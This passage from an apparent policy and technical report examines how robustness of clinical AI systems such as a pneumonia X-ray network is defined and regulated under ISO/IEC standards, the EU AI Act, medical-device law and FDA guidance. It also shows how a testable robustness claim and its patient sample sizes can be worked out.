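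Even if a hospital counts its doctors as part of the AI system, as in the earlier example of the blurred X-rays, the draft of Part 3 describes performance as how well the system "processes its inputs to produce outputs", which does not include the doctor's decision. A test of how well the system detects unusual inputs also does not cover what happens after a case is handed to a doctor. A detector would pass the test even if the radiologist on duty were dealing with an emergency and looked at the flagged X-rays six hours later.

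Field trials, as TR 24029-1 defines them, come closer to what a hospital needs because, according to a note to the definition, the situation under test includes the "environment and process of usage". In such a trial, the hospital could measure $a$ and $b$ as well as the network's sensitivity, and apply its tolerance to the share of sick patients who receive treatment.

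## Do medical-device rules supply what the definitions leave out?

Medical-device rules add some requirements that the ISO/IEC definition of robustness lacks. A manufacturer in the EU must name the patients a product is for, show that it benefits them and monitor it after sale. But the rules rarely limit how far performance may fall. The explicit robustness requirement in the EU's AI Act will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

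### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 to regulate AI systems according to their risk. The Act does not define robustness, but Article 15, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also "perform consistently" in all three over their whole lifecycle.

"Appropriate level" suggests the floor reading and "perform consistently" the tolerance reading, so a system would arguably have to pass both tests. With the earlier floor of 85% and tolerance of 5 points, neither example model would comply, because model A drops by 7 points and model B never reaches 85%. But Article 15 contains no floor or tolerance. Tamponi and colleagues call it vague because it sets objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025),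 in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15's second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that legislators knew something was missing.

Paragraph 4 is more demanding, requiring high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. For example, a hospital's record software might start sending patients' ages in months instead of years. A network that caught most of these errors might be appropriately robust, but the manufacturer would still have to explain why the network missed the rest. Both technical and organizational measures count, as in the draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's robustness series.

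The same paragraph requires manufacturers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale, or reduce it as far as possible. Suppose a pneumonia network misses an unusual form of the disease, doctors send those patients home, and the hospital records them as healthy. Training the network on these records then reinforces the mistake.

Adversarial examples appear in paragraph 5, which is about cybersecurity, whereas the draft of Part 3 treats them as a matter of robustness. The classification matters in practice because, under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, high-risk AI systems that meet that act's requirements count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. In 2026 legislators repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so their manufacturers cannot use the rule.

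Two other articles make Article 15 more useful to a hospital. Article 9 requires manufacturers to test against metrics and thresholds that they set beforehand and that suit the intended purpose, though here too the manufacturer chooses the metric. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the manufacturer has tested and that users can expect, along with known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The draft of Part 3 does not require developers to give buyers this information.

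### How and when Article 15 reaches medical devices

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. The list includes the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the corresponding regulation on laboratory tests. Under the MDR, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent organization authorized to assess products, has to examine it. The pneumonia network would therefore be high-risk. Its manufacturer would not need a second assessment, because the notified body would check compliance with Article 15 along with the requirements of device law.

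Legislators changed the timetable in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 15 would have applied to medical devices from 2 August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed this by a year. The reasons given in the text are that standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the responsible authorities. The main dates for devices, from the official version on EUR-Lex, are:

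| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| **1 August 2027** | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with device law and other product laws |
| **2 August 2027** | Commission decisions on where product law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| **2 September 2027** | Commission guidance and a template for monitoring plans |
| **2 August 2028** | Article 15 applies to AI in medical devices |
| **2 August 2030** | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

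Many products will be exempt from Article 15 for years. A manufacturer that sells the first copy of a network in July 2028 can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives the manufacturer a reason to avoid large changes, even if the network's performance is drifting and a redesign would help patients. The exemption ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it may be disputed whether a public hospital counts as one.

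The Commission could also narrow Article 15 before it applies. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where device law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. A manufacturer could argue that device law does, because Annex I of the MDR requires software to ensure repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. However, in the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council list poor robustness among the risks specific to AI and describe the AI Act as complementing product law without duplicating it. This implies that device law does not fully address robustness, which makes a complete exemption hard to defend.

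Machinery got a broader exemption. Legislators moved it to a different part of Annex I, so Article 15 no longer applies to it directly, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, a commentary for life-science companies, describes the arrangement for medical devices as more limited. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the same part of Annex I, in a separate bill on device law.

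### Do the ISO/IEC documents count as European standards?

If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, authorities in the EU assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary. This presumption of conformity applies only to European standards that were written at the European Commission's request and whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal.

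CEN and CENELEC adopted both ISO/IEC documents in 2023, but adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity. Adoption required national standards bodies to publish ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards by December 2023. CEN approved ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) on 17 December 2023, but it remained a Technical Report, so it is not a European standard. Tamponi and colleagues mistakenly call it the "existing harmonised standard" on robustness.

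Nor would a listing in the Official Journal change much in practice, because neither document sets requirements for products.

The Commission did ask for a standard with requirements. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists accuracy as the sixth item in the Commission's request and robustness as the seventh. CEN and CENELEC planned to cover both in Part 2 of a new series, EN 18229, the AI trustworthiness framework. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" and records progress on the draft in January and May 2026.

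The committee has since apparently rearranged the series. The German entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still has the old title, but its summary is about transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the title of Part 2 as "Transparency". Accuracy now has a separate Part 4, which DIN lists as a project that began on 4 August 2026. Robustness will presumably also get its own part, but none of these entries names one or defines robustness, so it is unclear whether the European standard will use ISO/IEC's wording.

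Even a finished standard may not suit hospitals. StandICT.eu describes the accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector". Its call for experts mentions companies with systems in Annex III of the AI Act, which covers uses such as recruitment and education, but most AI medical devices are high-risk under Annex I. The Omnibus partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to request further standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product law together.

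Other standards for the AI Act are further along. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists a 2026 quality management standard as published. But such a standard governs how a company works and does not set how many points of sensitivity its product may lose.

### What does EU device law require?

The MDR starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose. The manufacturer must state what the device does and which patients it is for, and the label, instructions and advertising count as part of that statement. The device must achieve its intended performance under normal conditions of use. This requirement is much narrower than "any circumstances", but a notified body can check it. If the instructions for the pneumonia network cover patients aged 12 and over, the manufacturer needs evidence for 13-year-olds.

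That evidence goes into a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer collects and assesses clinical data on safety, performance and benefit. The manufacturer must also justify its judgement of how much evidence is enough. *Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues* confirm how much this differs from the position elsewhere.

*The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews official documents on AI for reading medical images, which the reviewers found in April and May 2025. The EU legally requires clinical evaluation, monitoring after sale and robustness, while international bodies mostly only recommend performance tests and robustness. The reviewers found no common rules specific to image-reading systems, and concluded that the existing rules allow a wide range of technical measures that vary in effectiveness.

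Manufacturers must also manage risk, and most use ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard for medical-device risk management. Unlike the two AI documents, its European edition has been a harmonised standard under the MDR since 2022. ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer identifies what could go wrong, estimates the risk, compares it with criteria for acceptable risk, reduces it where necessary and checks the estimates against experience after sale.

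This process turns a performance drop into harm to patients. In the earlier example, the network's sensitivity was 88% on X-rays from fixed machines and 81% on portable ones. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia and one in ten missed patients suffers serious harm. Among 1,000 patients, the expected number who suffer serious harm is

$$100 \times 0.12 \times 0.1 = 1.2 \quad \text{(fixed)}, \qquad 100 \times 0.19 \times 0.1 = 1.9 \quad \text{(portable)}$$

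If the manufacturer accepts at most 1.5 per 1,000, the risk is too high on portable machines. In a screening programme where only 2% have pneumonia, the figures would be 0.24 and 0.38 per 1,000, so the same 7-point drop in sensitivity would be acceptable. The manufacturer could not distinguish these two cases using a tolerance for sensitivity alone.

ISO 14971 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so the manufacturer sets the criteria, much as developers set their own thresholds under the draft of Part 3. But the MDR limits manufacturers' freedom. They must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and a notified body reviews their work. BS/AAMI 34971 (2023), from the British and American standards bodies BSI and AAMI, gives non-binding advice on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

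After sale, the manufacturer must actively and systematically collect data on the device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. Its surveillance plan must include suitable indicators and threshold values for reassessing benefit and risk. The manufacturer of the pneumonia network could, for example, decide to investigate whenever sensitivity at a hospital falls below 85%.

### The United States and international guidance

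The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on guidance, which does not bind manufacturers. Its January 2025 draft guidance covers AI-enabled devices from design to monitoring. The draft recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients, reporting results for subgroups, and planning for possible changes in performance during use.

The FDA issued final guidance on planned changes in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of the pneumonia network might want to retrain it later on portable X-rays. The plan might require a sensitivity of at least 85% on both kinds of machine, measured on new test data. If the retrained network meets this requirement, the manufacturer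 can release it without a new application, but the plan does not cover a network that reaches only 83% on portable X-rays.

Submitting such a plan is voluntary, but once one is authorized, US law exempts a change from a new application only if the change is consistent with the plan. Unlike the draft of Part 3, this arrangement lets an outside body see the acceptance criteria before the manufacturer has the results.

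Some US rules on AI devices are binding regulations, including one for software that sorts radiology images so that doctors see urgent cases first. Manufacturers must test the software on enough cases from important patient groups and types of image acquisition to estimate performance for each, with confidence intervals. They must also show that the sorting is effective, for instance by showing that doctors review urgent images sooner. These requirements are more specific than anything in Article 15, but they apply to only one type of product.

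The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which regulators from several countries coordinate their rules, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They include using representative data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring models in use. Another is that developers should assess the "human-AI team" rather than the model alone. The principles are short and contain no thresholds, and they bind a manufacturer only where a national regulator adopts them.

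FUTURE-AI, a guideline that Lekadir and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025, gives more practical advice. An international group of 117 experts agreed on its 30 recommendations for trustworthy AI in healthcare. The three on robustness are that developers should identify the sources of variation in the data at the design stage, train on data that reflect them, and evaluate the system under realistic variations. For an X-ray network, the sources could include the scanner, the operator and the patient's position. Other recommendations cover tests at external sites, fairness between groups, regular audits and clinical usefulness. The guideline has no legal force, although a hospital could make parts of it binding in a purchase contract.

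### Which gaps do the rules fill?

The table compares the most relevant binding rules with the main sources of advice.

| Gap in the definitions | Binding rules | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Named circumstances** | MDR (intended purpose); AI Act, Article 13, from 2028 | FUTURE-AI, IMDRF |
| **Subgroups** | US regulation on image-sorting software; AI Act, Article 13, from 2028, "when appropriate" | FDA draft, FUTURE-AI |
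| **Minimum benefit** | MDR (benefits must outweigh risks) | FUTURE-AI |
| **Monitoring** | MDR (surveillance plan) | FDA draft, IMDRF, FUTURE-AI |
| **Human use** | MDR (errors in use); AI Act, Article 14, from 2028 | IMDRF, FUTURE-AI |

Device law covers the circumstances that the definitions leave out fairly well. It requires the manufacturer to define an intended purpose, which specifies the patients and uses the device is meant for. ISO 14971 extends the analysis to foreseeable misuse outside that purpose, such as using the pneumonia network on a newborn. But the manufacturer chooses the intended purpose, so if the network fails on patients over 80, the manufacturer can exclude them instead of improving the network. Such an exclusion can be legitimate, as with the restriction of the lung cancer model EAGLE to primary tumours, but it leaves a hospital with many patients over 80 without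 a suitable product.

The rules protect subgroups less well. The MDR requires manufacturers to specify the intended patient groups but has no general rule requiring them to report performance separately for each. Article 13 of the AI Act will require the instructions to include performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which leaves room for a manufacturer to decide that including it is not appropriate. The Omnibus makes it easier to obtain the sensitive personal data needed for some comparisons, such as those by ethnicity. The new Article 4a allows manufacturers and hospitals to process such data to detect bias if this is strictly necessary and they protect the data, but it does not require hospitals to look for bias.

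Unlike the definition of robustness, the MDR requires a manufacturer to show that a network's benefits outweigh its risks before selling it in the EU, however consistently the network performs. The MDR also counts outcomes related to diagnosis as clinical benefits, so a manufacturer may be able to rely on evidence that the network detects pneumonia accurately, without a trial showing that more patients receive the right treatment. Relying on such evidence would favour network J in the earlier example over network K, although K helped the radiologist find more patients.

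The usual US route to market has a different weakness. Most AI devices qualify by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, so the minimum performance required depends on the older device. Suppose each new product may be up to 3 percentage points less sensitive than the one before. If the first has a sensitivity of 90%, the fourth could have 81%. The FDA often demands more evidence, but equivalence alone does not guarantee that a product helps patients.

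EU law already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices, but they depend on hospitals for the data. A company may never learn which patients cleared by its software turned out to have pneumonia. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require hospitals that use high-risk systems to monitor them according to the instructions. This should improve reporting of obvious failures, but it will help less with slow drift, which is hard to detect without a record of the correct diagnoses.

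The rules on human use mostly concern design and training. Under the MDR, manufacturers must reduce the risk of errors in use and take account of users' knowledge and working environment. Article 14 of the AI Act will require them to design systems so that human overseers can remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Hospitals already have to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of it. None of these rules generally requires a manufacturer to measure how many flagged patients doctors treat, which mattered most in the earlier example of doctors ignoring flags. The IMDRF's principle on the human-AI team comes closest, but it is only advice.

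### One definition for all sectors, or a medical one?

With a single definition of robustness, a company that sells image software to hospitals and factories can use the same terms and many of the same test methods for both. The AI Act also applies across sectors, so with separate definitions a manufacturer could get one result under device law and another under Article 15 of the Act. The ISO/IEC documents are already inconsistent about whether robustness is part of reliability or the other way round, and a separate medical vocabulary could add to the confusion.

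The case for medical rules is that the relevant circumstances differ by sector. Tamponi and colleagues point out that medical systems may need to handle patients with several illnesses, or CT scans that vary by scanner model, patient size and radiation dose. A general standard is unlikely to list these. They also argue that tolerances should be lower where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions, and they propose adding sector-specific standards to the general ones.

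A different definition would not achieve much by itself. FUTURE-AI, a guideline written by and for people in medicine, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance and accuracy under expected or unexpected variations in the input data. This is narrower than ISO/IEC's definition because it leaves out hardware failures, but it also has no metric, list of conditions or limit. FUTURE-AI is more useful to a hospital because it recommends that developers find out which variations occur in practice and test for them. The planned healthcare part of ISO/IEC 22989 could therefore keep the general definition, as long as a medical standard with requirements specifies the conditions, the patient groups and who approves the tolerance.

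## How can a robustness claim for a clinical system be stated and tested?

A testable robustness claim specifies the result that should stay stable, the changes it should withstand and the largest acceptable drop in that result. Finding enough patients to test the claim can take years.

### The parts of a claim

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation with four parts. The *target* is what should remain stable, such as a network's sensitivity. The *modifier* is what changes, such as the scanner. The *domain* is the range of changes that the claim covers, for example a switch from a fixed machine to either of two portable models. (This is a different idea from the domain of use.) The *tolerance* is the largest change in the target that the claim allows. If $T$ is the target, $M$ the modifier, $D$ the domain, $\alpha$ the tolerance and $d$ a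 measure of distance, the target is robust if

$$d\left(T,\; T_{\text{do}(M=m)}\right) \leq \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } D$$

The term $\text{do}(M=m)$, from research on causation, means that somebody sets the modifier to $m$, rather than selecting cases in which it happened to be $m$. A claim of robustness to the scanner is therefore about what would happen if the same patients were X-rayed on the other machine, not about the sicker patients who usually have portable X-rays. A claim of robustness to the site is broader, because moving to another hospital changes the patients, staff and equipment together.

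Apart from this causal element, the formula is close to the tolerance reading of the ISO/IEC definition. It needs two adjustments before a hospital can use it. First, the formula counts gains as well as drops, so a network whose sensitivity rose by 8 points at a new hospital would break a 5-point tolerance. A hospital would want to limit only the drop. Second, the formula needs a minimum performance level, because a consistently bad network can pass. Freiesleben and Grote remark that a model that does badly even on data like its training data has more serious problems than a lack of robustness.

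Freiesleben and Grote prefer their definition of robustness to the phrase "out-of-distribution generalization", which doesn't specify which distribution the model should handle or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Their definition also covers targets other than performance. For example, some products highlight the part of an X-ray that most influenced the score, and Freiesleben and Grote cite research in which slight noise changed such highlights considerably. If doctors rely on the highlighted area, its stability needs a separate claim, because sensitivity could stay the same while the highlight moves from the lung to the shoulder.

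Tamponi and colleagues reduce the scheme to two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and argue that the answers depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. They compare two published studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, researchers tested a network for kidney cancer on tissue slides with six kinds of adversarial attack. In the second, researchers trained a network for tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured the AUC before and after the change, but neither result can be used to judge robustness to the other kind of change. The tuberculosis study also shows how easily a test can introduce an unintended second change. The Chinese data recorded confirmed tuberculosis and the American data only features associated with it, so the definition of the disease changed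 along with the population.

Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would define the terms and principles, and domain-specific standards would list the perturbations that matter in each domain, with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, to which developers could add their experience between official updates, partly because a benchmark can become obsolete within months.

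Some material for a medical list already exists. The healthcare guideline recommends an inventory of variations, and its preprint, *FUTURE-AI* (2023), suggests differences in equipment, technical faults and variation in how people acquire and annotate data. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) offers 40 perturbations for eight types of medical imaging, 28 of them specific to medicine. In its tests of models that outline structures in an image, 9 of the 15 most damaging perturbations were specific to medicine, so a general list of blur and noise would have missed them. However, these perturbations do not replace data from new sites.

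### What an audit adds to a test

Someone also has to check whether the test supports the claim. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) call this check an audit and aimed to list what any such audit should cover. They found 2,890 records from January 2019 to February 2026, kept 74 studies, and condensed the relevant passages into 43 requirements in 16 categories.

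An audit of a clinical robustness claim should state which changes it covers and justify what it excludes. The data should include enough examples from the relevant groups and enough rare cases, and the auditor should compare robustness between groups. If the system rejects uncertain outputs or sends them to a person, the auditor should compare its behaviour with and without this safeguard and state what the person is allowed to do. The auditor should also disclose what they could not inspect. For instance, a hospital that can only submit X-rays and read the scores can measure sensitivity but cannot check whether its own old X-rays were in the training data.

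Owotogbe and colleagues then asked practitioners to rate each requirement. They invited 1,720 people and received usable answers from 128. Of the ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree", and every requirement had at least 71% agreement. Respondents' comments led to a 44th requirement, which covers components from outside suppliers and has not been rated.

This support is weaker than it sounds. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and 57% were between 18 and 24 years old. The statements were also hard to disagree with, since few people would object to checking data quality. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have leaned towards favourable answers, and that the requirements still need testing in real audits. The requirements are useful as a checklist, but nobody yet knows whether they help auditors catch more faulty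 claims.

### A specimen claim

Suppose the manufacturer of the pneumonia network wants to make a claim that a hospital could check. It might read as follows, with invented figures throughout:

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| **System** | Version 4 of the network, with a flagging threshold of 0.3 and its rule for rejecting X-rays |
| **Intended patients** | Emergency patients aged 12 and over with suspected pneumonia |
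| **Expected conditions** | Patients aged 18 to 79 at hospital A, on fixed X-ray machines |
| **Named changes** | Scanner: two listed portable models. Site: hospital B, which supplied no training data. Age group: 12 to 17, and 80 and over |
| **Metric** | Sensitivity. Two radiologists who cannot see the network's output decide who has pneumonia, and a third settles disagreements |
| **Tolerance** | Sensitivity drops by less than 5 percentage points under each named change |
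| **Floor** | At least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity under every condition |
| **Subgroups** | The floor also applies separately to women, to men and to patients with chronic lung disease |
| **Rejected inputs** | The network rejects at most 10% of X-rays under any condition. A radiologist reads them within an hour. A rejected patient with pneumonia counts as found only if the radiologist finds the pneumonia within that hour |
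| **Decision rule** | The claim holds only if the 95% confidence intervals exclude a 5-point drop and a result below the floor |
| **Expiry** | The claim lapses if the manufacturer changes the network, the threshold or the rejection rule |

The floor includes specificity because a network that flagged every patient would have 100% sensitivity everywhere. The wording also covers Tamponi and colleagues' two questions of what should stay stable (sensitivity) and what may change (the scanner, site and age group).

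The line on rejected inputs has the largest effect on the result. Suppose hospital B tests 600 patients with pneumonia, and the network rejects 60 of their X-rays and flags 486 of the other 540. Sensitivity is 90% if the evaluator excludes the rejected X-rays, but 81% (486 of 600) if those patients count as missed. If a radiologist finds the pneumonia in 51 of the 60 within an hour and those patients count as detected, sensitivity is 89.5% (537 of 600). Whether the network meets the floor therefore depends on how the evaluator counts rejected X-rays, which most claims don't state.

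Leaving the rejected X-rays out is the worst choice, because a vendor could then improve the result by rejecting every difficult image. Counting them all as missed is right for the network alone but ignores the radiologist. The specimen claim covers the network and radiologist together, and its one-hour limit means that a hospital without a radiologist at night cannot take credit for X-rays that wait until morning. The cap on rejections is still necessary, because without it a network that rejected everything would score as well as the radiologist without saving any work.

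Rejection depends on an estimate of how uncertain the network is about each patient. The claim uses both such estimates and robustness. Freiesleben and Grote consider the estimates most useful for individual predictions, where a doctor can give little weight to an uncertain score, and robustness most useful for judging the model as a whole.

### How many patients does the test need?

Take the change of site. The evaluator wants to show that sensitivity at hospital B is less than 5 points lower than at hospital A. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Assume that sensitivity is truly 90% at both hospitals and that each contributes $n$ patients with pneumonia. The measured difference between the hospitals then varies by chance, with a standard error of

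$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

The evaluator can rule out a 5-point drop only if the measured drop plus 1.96 standard errors is below 5 points. With this rule, a network whose true drop is 5 points has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing (a one-sided $\alpha$ of 0.025). But a good network can also fail by bad luck. Even when the true drop is zero, the measured drop exceeds 0.84 standard errors in 20% of tests. An evaluator who accepts this 20% risk, and so has 80% power, needs $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors to fit within 5 points:

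$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 565$$

That is 565 patients *with pneumonia* at each hospital. If 20% of the tested patients have it, as in the earlier emergency department, each hospital has to test about 2,800 people. In a screening programme with a prevalence of 2%, each hospital would have to test about 28,000.

With 565 sick patients per hospital, 1.96 standard errors come to about 3.5 points, so the network passes only if the measured drop is below 1.5 points. The draft of Part 3 of the ISO/IEC series makes no allowance for chance, so a network whose true drop was exactly 5 points would pass its test about half the time.

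Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| What the evaluator wants to show | True situation | Sick patients per site | Patients tested per site at 20% prevalence | At 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drop below 10 points** | No drop from 90% | 142 | 710 | 7,100 |
| **Drop below 5 points** | No drop from 90% | 565 | 2,825 | 28,250 |
| **Drop below 5 points** | Drop from 90% to 88% | 1,704 | 8,520 | 85,200 |
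| **Drop below 2.5 points** | No drop from 90% | 2,258 | 11,290 | 112,900 |
| **Sensitivity above 85%** | 90% at the new site | 283 | 1,415 | 14,150 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of patients required. Freiesleben and Grote point out that software supporting clinical decisions needs a much lower tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers, so the systems with the most at stake also need the most patients for testing. The third row, which triples the sample, is probably the most realistic, since few networks lose no performance in a new hospital.

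The floor test in the last row needs the fewest patients to show something useful about a new site. A floor is a fixed number, so the evaluator needs no patients from hospital A, and chance affects only one of the two figures being compared. Testing the floor takes 283 sick patients in total, whereas testing the 5-point tolerance takes 1,130. A hospital that cares only whether the network is good enough for its own patients could reasonably use the floor test alone.

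Published tests often fall far short of these numbers. The Indiana X-rays in the study by Zech and colleagues included 39 cases of pneumonia.

### Rare diseases, small groups and many changes

If a disease affects 1 in 1,000 of the people tested, each site would have to test about 565,000 people to find 565 cases. No hospital can test that many people before buying software. Developers of a network for a rare disease can therefore make the same claim as the pneumonia network's developers, but they can't test it in the same way.

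Small groups within a common disease cause a similar problem. Suppose adolescents aged 12 to 17 make up 3% of the pneumonia cases in the emergency department. To reach 565 adolescent cases, the evaluator needs about 18,800 cases of all ages, which at 20% prevalence means testing about 94,000 patients. An evaluator who stopped at 565 cases of all ages would have about 17 adolescents. With 17 patients on each side of a comparison, 2.8 standard errors are about 29 points, so the test could rule out only a very large drop in sensitivity among adolescents. The formula is also unreliable for such small samples. Owotogbe and colleagues would have the auditor state how the shortage limits the conclusion. For the specimen claim, this would mean withdrawing the 5-point tolerance for adolescents or marking it as untested.

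Each change added to a claim also makes the claim harder to confirm. Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, every state in the domain has equal weight, however unlikely it is, and a single failure means the target is not robust. The specimen claim has four comparisons (portable machines, hospital B, teenagers and patients over 80). If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a network that none of the changes affects has a 41% chance of passing all four, since $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. With ten comparisons, the chance is 11%. To raise the chance of passing them all to 80%, the evaluator would need about 920 sick patients per condition for four comparisons and about 1,140 for ten.

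Testing more changes does not increase the risk of wrongly accepting the claim. If one of ten changes causes a 5-point drop, the network has to pass the test for that change, and its chance of doing so is at most 2.5%. The risk can grow if the vendor may drop the changes that the network failed and advertise the rest, which is a good reason to fix the list before the test.

Testing artificial changes takes far fewer patients because the evaluator can apply all of them to the same X-rays. Suppose added noise changes the network's answer for 4% of sick patients, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The standard error then depends only on that 4%, and about 126 sick patients are enough to rule out a 5-point drop. The evaluator can reuse these patients for every perturbation in a list like the one in *MedFM-Robust*. A developer may therefore have enough patients to test forty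 kinds of image damage but too few to test the network at a second hospital.

If there isn't enough money for every test, somebody has to choose which ones to run. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* proposes writing the priorities for each task into a specification beforehand, and lists worst-case performance and comparisons between subsets of the data among the possible measures. For the pneumonia network, the tests on hospital B and the portable machines would probably come first, because every buyer is a new site and a missed diagnosis would do the most harm to patients on portable machines.

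### Pooled sites, enriched samples and staged release

A manufacturer can reduce the burden on each hospital by pooling results from several. Ten new hospitals with 57 sick patients each provide about as many sick patients as one hospital with 565, and they cover far more variety in scanners and patients. But the pooled result is an average, which can hide poor performance at one hospital or in a small group of patients. With 57 sick patients per hospital, the evaluator would probably notice a 40-point drop at one hospital, but not a 10-point drop.

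Pooling results across hospitals supports a claim about hospitals on average, but a buyer needs to know about one hospital. Suppose the average drop in performance across hospitals is zero, but the true drops vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. About one hospital in nine would then lose more than 5 points. A manufacturer who pools results should therefore report this variation along with the average. Pooling is also riskier for the AUC than for sensitivity, because differences in prevalence between hospitals can inflate a pooled AUC, as they did in the study by Zech and colleagues.

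An enriched sample contains a higher proportion of sick patients than the hospital would normally see. The evaluator searches old records for 565 cases of pneumonia and adds a similar number of healthy patients, so the test uses about 1,100 X-rays instead of the 28,000 in the screening programme. Searching records can also find teenagers or patients with a rare disease. Sensitivity is measured only on sick patients, so their share of the sample does not distort it, but the evaluator must correct the PPV for the true prevalence.

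The more serious weakness is that old records identify only the cases that doctors recognized. Suppose doctors recognized 80 of 100 pneumonia cases, and the network finds 76 of those 80 but only 10 of the 20 they missed. Its true sensitivity is 86%, but the sensitivity measured on the enriched sample is 95%. If doctors at hospital B recognize fewer cases than those at hospital A, the sample can also hide a real drop in sensitivity from A to B. A panel that rereads a random selection of X-rays recorded as healthy would find some of the missed cases, but at low prevalence it would have to read a great many.

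In a staged release, the hospital starts using the network before the evidence is complete, but limits the harm it can do. At first the network might run silently, or a radiologist might read every X-ray regardless of the score. The hospital expands the network's role once it has enough cases to test the claim. An emergency department that tests 10,000 patients a year at 20% prevalence would see 565 cases in about three and a half months, while a screening programme of the same size would need almost three years because prevalence is lower.

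Owotogbe and colleagues' requirements fit this approach well. They include robustness checks before each release, a stated list of what the hospital monitors and how often, and a new assessment after important changes. If the required conditions are not met, the response could be to stop the release, pause the system or return to an earlier version. Tying results to specific actions in this way goes further than the legal duties to monitor a device.

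A staged release creates two statistical problems. If the evaluator looks at the data every month and approves the network at the first good result, the chance of approving a bad network rises above 2.5%, so the evaluator needs to fix the analysis dates in advance, along with a stricter approval rule for the early analyses. Also, once radiologists read only the flagged X-rays, nobody learns about the cases the network missed, so the hospital would have to keep sending some unflagged X-rays to a radiologist for as long as it wants to measure the network's sensitivity.

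Of these remedies, only a staged release tests the network on the buyer's own patients with the buyer's own staff. Freiesleben and Grote suggest that medicine may need prospective studies of how clinicians and models work together, and the early stages of a release could serve as such a study. The remedies work best in combination. An enriched sample can cheaply rule out a network that is not fit to install, pooled sites can show how much its performance varies, and only a network that has passed both tests should reach patients. For a disease that affects 1 in 1,000, even a staged release will not produce 565 cases at one hospital, so hospitals using the software would have to share their results.

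### Changes that nobody named

A list of named changes covers only the changes its writers thought of. Freiesleben and Grote describe a network for diabetic eye disease that matched certified specialists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because staff had taken them in poor light. The system might have passed every test of a claim that named the camera, the site and the patients' ages, and still have rejected the clinic's photographs. On this view, "any circumstances" is the more honest wording, because it at least makes the manufacturer responsible for conditions nobody foresaw.

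However, no useful system can satisfy a universal robustness claim. Freiesleben and Grote support this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that every model does worse under some distribution of data. Tamponi and colleagues likewise concede that identifying every risk is unrealistic. A hospital given a universal claim knows no more about how the system performs in poor lighting than a hospital given a list of conditions that omits lighting, but the second hospital can see the omission and ask about it.

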